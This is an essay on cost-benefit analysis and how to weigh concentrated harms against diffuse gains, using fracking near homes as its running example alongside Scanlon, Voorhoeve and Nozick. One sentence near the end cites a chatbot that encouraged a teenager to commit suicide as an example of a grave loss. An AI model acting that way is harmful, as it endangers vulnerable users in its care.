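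Many economists would help the losers through taxes and benefits instead of changing the policy. Suppose a rule would give poor families benefits worth $60 million and cost everyone else $100 million. A tax might deliver the same $60 million at a cost of $80 million, with $20 million lost because people work a little less. The tax would help the poor families just as much and cost everyone else less. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, adds that the rule would probably discourage work too. If its benefits shrink as people earn more, people have less reason to earn, just as they would under a tax.

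The claim that redistributive rules discourage work is a poor argument against protecting people who live near gas wells. Hemel gives the example of a rule that makes airlines provide more legroom. Tall people earn more on average, so the rule would favour the better-off, but it would not affect how much people work, because earning more doesn't make anyone taller. A buffer around wells likewise protects whoever lives near them, whatever they earn.

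Another defence of simply adding up the money, which Hicks made in 1941, is that people who lose from one change will gain from others. Suppose a country accepts 10,000 technologies like the one in the running example, and the losses fall at random. About 90 percent of people never lose and end up $10,000 ahead. Another 9 percent lose once and end up roughly where they started, and about 0.5 percent end up behind. But if the losses always fall on the same million people, each of them loses ten times and ends up $90,000 behind.

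Real losses do not fall at random. Many Appalachian gas counties had been losing jobs since the steel industry collapsed, long before fracking began there. But the average county with promising shale gained from fracking, so a place that loses from one change can gain from the next.

### Drilling, and then undoing it

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change can pass the compensation test and that reversing it can pass too. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only residents of a valley where drilling would mean more gas and less clean water.

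| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before drilling | 2 tanks of water | 1 canister of gas |
| After drilling | 1 tank of water | 2 canisters of gas |

Ann would rather have one tank of water and one canister of gas than two tanks of water, and Bob would rather have one of each than two canisters of gas. If they drill, Bob could give Ann a canister. She would then have one of each, which she prefers to what she had before, and he would still have his one canister. Drilling therefore passes the test.

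Suppose they have drilled and Bob has given Ann nothing. If they could undo the drilling, Ann would have two tanks again and could give one to Bob. He would then have a tank of water and a canister of gas, which he prefers to two canisters, and she would be no worse off. Undoing the drilling therefore passes the test too. The problem arises because Bob has not compensated Ann. If he had given her the canister, they could not both gain by going back, as long as he would rather have a canister of gas than a tank of water.

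*Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* quotes Markovits, one of the critics who say that this invalidates the test. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008) reply in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that such reversals can happen only in very limited circumstances. According to the New Palgrave entry, adding up gains and losses causes no contradiction if relative prices stay the same. Fracking changed relative prices, since it nearly halved the wholesale price of gas. But the average gain was only about $150 per person, too little to change how much most people care about clean water. The objection would be stronger for a technology that changed most wages and prices at once, as advanced AI might.

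A more practical objection is that the winners usually keep their gains. Neither the neighbours of gas wells nor most workers displaced by trade received much compensation. Hicks recognised this problem, writing that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He wanted economists to consider every reform together with a scheme for compensating the losers, including the scheme's cost. Compensating them through taxes works only if legislatures raise those taxes, and *Democratic Law and Economics* argues that the taxes economists recommend clash with how ordinary citizens think about tax.

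Adding up the money for fracking requires a dollar value for the harm to health. Nobody has published one, but a rough estimate is possible. If older people live near wells in the same proportion as newborns, about 350,000 live within 1 km of a fracked well and 1.1 million within 3 km. One extra death a year per 1,000 of them would mean roughly 350 to 1,100 deaths, or $3.5 billion to $11 billion a year at the $10 million Muller used for an early death. The 1,000 or so extra low-weight births would add about $1 billion, even at $1 million each.

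Subtracting these harms and Hausman and Kellogg's highest climate cost, $28 billion, from the gain they estimate, $48 billion a year, leaves at least $8 billion. But that climate cost assumes $40 of damage per ton of carbon dioxide. At the $190 that Muller used, it could reach $133 billion, which would make the total heavily negative. Whether fracking passes the test depends much more on climate damage, which is diffuse, than on the harm to people living beside the wells.

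### A dollar matters more to someone who has lost many

A family that loses $10,000 gives up the least important things first, such as a holiday, and then things that matter more, such as car repairs or the rent. The last dollar of a large loss therefore hurts more than the first. Ten thousand families that lose $1 each give up almost nothing, but their losses add up to the same $10,000, so the total doesn't show the difference in harm.

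Economists describe how quickly extra dollars lose their value with a number called curvature. If the curvature is 1, also known as logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone on $80,000 as to someone on $40,000. If it is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much. For a person with a given income, the loss then counts as

- curvature 1: income × ln(income ÷ income left after the loss)
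- curvature 2: loss × (income ÷ income left after the loss)

Suppose everyone in the running example has an income of $40,000. The $1 gains still count as $1 each, so only the losses change.

| Curvature | A $10,000 loss counts as | Total | A $30,000 loss counts as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (adding up the money) | $10,000 | +$90 million | $30,000 | +$70 million |
| 1 | $11,500 | +$88.5 million | $55,500 | +$44.5 million |
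| 1.4 | $12,200 | +$87.8 million | $74,100 | +$25.9 million |
| 2 | $13,300 | +$86.7 million | $120,000 | −$20 million |

Adjusting for how concentrated a loss is hardly matters when someone loses a quarter of their income. It can reverse the result only when the loss takes most of what a person has and the value of an extra dollar falls quickly as people get richer.

The harm from a loss depends on its size and on how long people have to absorb it. Suppose a Pennsylvania family on $40,000 a year lost $26,000 on its house because of a new gas well. Absorbed in one year, the loss would count as $42,000 with a curvature of 1 and $74,000 with a curvature of 2. Spread over 20 years at $1,300 a year, it would count as less than $27,000 with either curvature. Savings, insurance and low-interest loans can therefore prevent much of the extra harm that a larger weight is meant to capture.

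Governments that count a dollar as worth more to some people than to others usually base this on income instead of the size of the loss. They multiply each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight, which is higher for poorer groups. Britain's Treasury has recommended such weights and the World Bank used them for a time, but American agencies had rarely if ever used them, according to *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights*.

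That changed briefly in November 2023, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that reviews federal regulations, revised its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Under OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), agencies could use

weight = (median income of the group ÷ US median income) to the power −1.4

With a US median household income of $75,000, a dollar counted as $4.70 for a household earning $25,000, $1 for one earning $75,000 and 25 cents for one earning $200,000.

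*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Febrizio, Hay and Xie, reports that the revised guidance applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump's *Executive Order 14192* (White House, 2025) ordered OMB to revoke the revised guidance and reinstate the 2003 version. Companion guidance with the same weights lasted until 8 April, when OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version.

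The weights had also been unpopular with specialists. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against them. Weights can justify very wasteful spending. For a household with an income of $25,000, an agency could spend up to $93,000 to protect a $20,000 mobile home from flooding, although the family would probably rather have $30,000 in cash. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) argue in *Efficiency without Apology* for keeping weights out of the core analysis. For analysts who do use them, David Greenberg helped devise a compromise, described by the think tank Equitable Growth (2025), that keeps every weight between 0.2 and 5 so that effects on the very poor do not outweigh everyone else's.

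Hendren (2019), in *Efficient Welfare Weights*, argues that even the compensation test supports giving more weight to gains to the poor. If it costs taxpayers $1.50 to get $1 to a poor family, because higher taxes discourage work, a policy that delivers the $1 directly saves taxpayers $1.50. Hemel's point limits this argument, since a policy that helps people only while they earn little also discourages work.

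None of these income weights accounts for how concentrated the losses are. In the running example everyone has the same income and therefore the same weight, so 1,000 losses of $10,000 count as much as 10 million losses of $1. OMB's formula would more than double both the gains and the losses.

Income weights do not necessarily favour fracking's neighbours. They would increase the value of poor households' losses near wells, but also of their savings on gas. The $50 a head that households gained from cheaper gas would count as about $230 for someone on $25,000 and $13 for someone on $200,000. Royalties would count for less, because households on more than $200,000 gained most from them. The 2023 guidance did not apply the weights to risks of death, so the value of the largest measured harm near wells would not have changed. Hahn and Muller found that a stricter limit on fine particles, a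 kind of air pollution, could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and fail a weighted one.

The choice of weights again matters most for climate harm. OMB's formula would give a farmer abroad who lives on $2,000 a year a weight of about 160, so even modest harm to poor countries could outweigh all the American gains. Greenberg's cap would reduce that weight to 5.

### A crushed hand and a football match

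Weights still let a large enough number of tiny gains outweigh any harm. Many people find this hard to accept, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a famous example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him painful shocks. His colleagues can't free him without interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match has an hour left.

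Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. He holds that we must be able to justify our actions to each affected person individually. No viewer could reasonably tell Jones that 15 minutes of football matter more than his pain, and adding viewers doesn't change this because each has the same weak complaint.

This reasoning is less helpful when people on both sides have a lot to lose, as when rescuers can save either one person's life or a thousand people's legs. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed adding up only claims serious enough to be relevant. A smaller harm is relevant if a person may spare themselves that harm instead of sparing a stranger the larger one. Lost legs count against a death because a person may save their own legs instead of a stranger's life. Headaches do not, however many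 there are, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

Alastair Norcross had already argued against limits of this kind in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Lowering the speed limit on American highways to 50 miles an hour would save many lives and mainly inconvenience drivers, but most people don't think the government is obliged to do it. If they are right, enough inconvenience can outweigh some deaths, and it is hard to see why enough headaches could not. Limits can also produce odd choices. Enough broken toes might outweigh a lost leg, and enough lost legs might outweigh a death, yet no number of broken toes would outweigh a death. Voorhoeve accepts that, on his view, the right choice between two groups can depend on whether rescuers could also have helped a third.

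One reply to Norcross is that drivers get the convenience as well as the risk, so each of them might accept the higher speed limit for their own sake. Scanlon similarly allows that a society may build television masts even though some workers will be hurt, if it takes reasonable precautions. An older person living beside a fracked well faced a worse trade-off, because the well raised their risk of death about three times as much as cheaper gas heating lowered it. Americans gained $150 a year on average, which would not make up the difference for most people.

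On Scanlon's view, a saving of $150 could not justify harming a baby's health. But cheaper heating also prevented perhaps 10,000 winter deaths a year. The saving was trivial for most families, but it could decide whether someone who could not afford to heat their home survived the winter. That person's claim is as serious as the claim of anyone living near a well, so Voorhoeve would count it, and heating probably saved about ten times as many lives as were lost near wells. Compared with no gas boom, fracking does well even under a theory designed to protect the few from the many.

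It does less well against fracking with a 1 km buffer around homes. Suppose the buffer cost $480 million a year, 1 percent of the national gain, and gas customers paid all of it. Gas would cost 2.3 cents more per thousand cubic feet, which undoes about 0.7 percent of the fall in price. If winter deaths rose in proportion, about 70 more people would die each year. The buffer might prevent about 350 deaths among older people and 460 low-weight births. These figures are rough, but they show that a philosopher cannot dismiss small price rises as mere money, because a rise of a few cents can cause deaths when enough customers pay it.

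Ruan (2026) applies a similar limit to AI in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, arguing that some losses are so serious that no gain elsewhere makes up for them. Ruan deliberately leaves out a formula, so anyone applying the theory would still have to decide which losses are that serious. A teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide has suffered such a loss, but a graduate who spends an extra year looking for a first job probably has not.

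### Harms that need permission

Some philosophers think the size of a harm matters less than how it came about. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people have rights that others may not violate for the sake of a larger total. On this view, a company may not poison a family's water even if its customers would save more than the family would lose, just as a thief may not take a coat even if it would keep him warmer than its owner. The family's consent would change this, and full compensation might too.

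On this view, not every loser has a complaint. Owners of old gas wells lost about $30 billion a year because new wells lowered the price, but nobody has a right to a high price. Leaving out their loss would raise Hausman and Kellogg's estimate of the national gain from $48 billion to $78 billion. Similarly, an illustrator whose clients switch to cheaper AI images has not been wronged, though she may be much poorer. But someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate has wronged her, even if the software is worth billions to other people.

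Rights also affect the sums themselves. Suppose a driller would gain $5,000 for each neighbour of a site. Each neighbour could pay at most $1,000 to keep the place quiet, but would want $8,000 to put up with the noise. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, buying it would cost the driller more than the gain from drilling, so nobody drills. If the driller has a right to drill, the neighbours cannot afford to buy it, and the well goes ahead. Anyone comparing gains and losses has to decide first who had the right, because the size of the loss depends on it.

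The usual reply is that requiring everyone's consent would block most useful change. Almost any road, power station or airport puts somebody at risk without asking them, and one resident could stop a project that would help millions. More than 2 million people probably live within 1 km of a fracked well, and no company could get consent from all of them. A vote does not solve the problem, because the outvoted minority has not consented. In 2014 the voters of Denton, Texas, a city above the Barnett shale, banned fracking within its limits, and the state legislature overrode the ban the next year.

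A less demanding rule, which lawyers call a liability rule, would let companies go ahead if they paid for the harm. Under a property rule, they would need permission first. Schmitz and Zerbe warn that compensation can be expensive once the cost of arranging it is included. For fracking it would probably have been affordable, since a levy of under 5 cents per thousand cubic feet of gas could have covered $480 million in payments and another $480 million in running costs.

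Fracking's record on consent is mixed. Mineral owners agreed to the drilling by signing leases, but nobody could have told them the full risk until researchers published their studies of births and deaths. Their neighbours without mineral rights never had a chance to refuse, and most of them received nothing. Someone who thinks these neighbours had a right to clean air and water would say drillers wronged them, even if the national gain was ten times what Hausman and Kellogg estimated.

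### What better evidence could settle

Researchers could still resolve several of these disputes. They could replace the rough estimate of 350 to 1,100 deaths a year by matching older people's medical records to street addresses instead of ZIP codes. They could also follow the same families through a factory closure, a gas boom and the arrival of a data centre to learn whether the losses keep falling on the same people. Hicks's long-run argument assumes they do not. Colorado has generally required new wells to be at least 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) from homes since 2021, so economists could also measure what a buffer costs.

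Evidence can only partly settle how much more a large loss should count. Economists can estimate curvature from what people pay for insurance, which shows how much worse one large loss is than many small ones for the same person. Using that number to compare two people assumes that a dollar matters equally to both if their incomes are equal. Insurance records can't test that assumption, which is Hicks's problem with the thermometers. Nor can any study show whether enough small savings could ever justify a serious harm to a child, or whether a family has a right to quiet.

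People who disagree about those questions might still agree about what a state should have done. If a 1 km buffer really cost $480 million a year and prevented 350 deaths, worth $3.5 billion, it would pass the ordinary compensation test by a wide margin, and by a wider one if large losses counted for more. Voorhoeve would favour it because the harms it prevents are more serious than those it causes, and Nozick's followers would favour it because it stops companies imposing a risk on people without their consent. If the buffer cost $5 billion instead, it would fail the ordinary test, and people's answers to those questions would affect whether they supported it.
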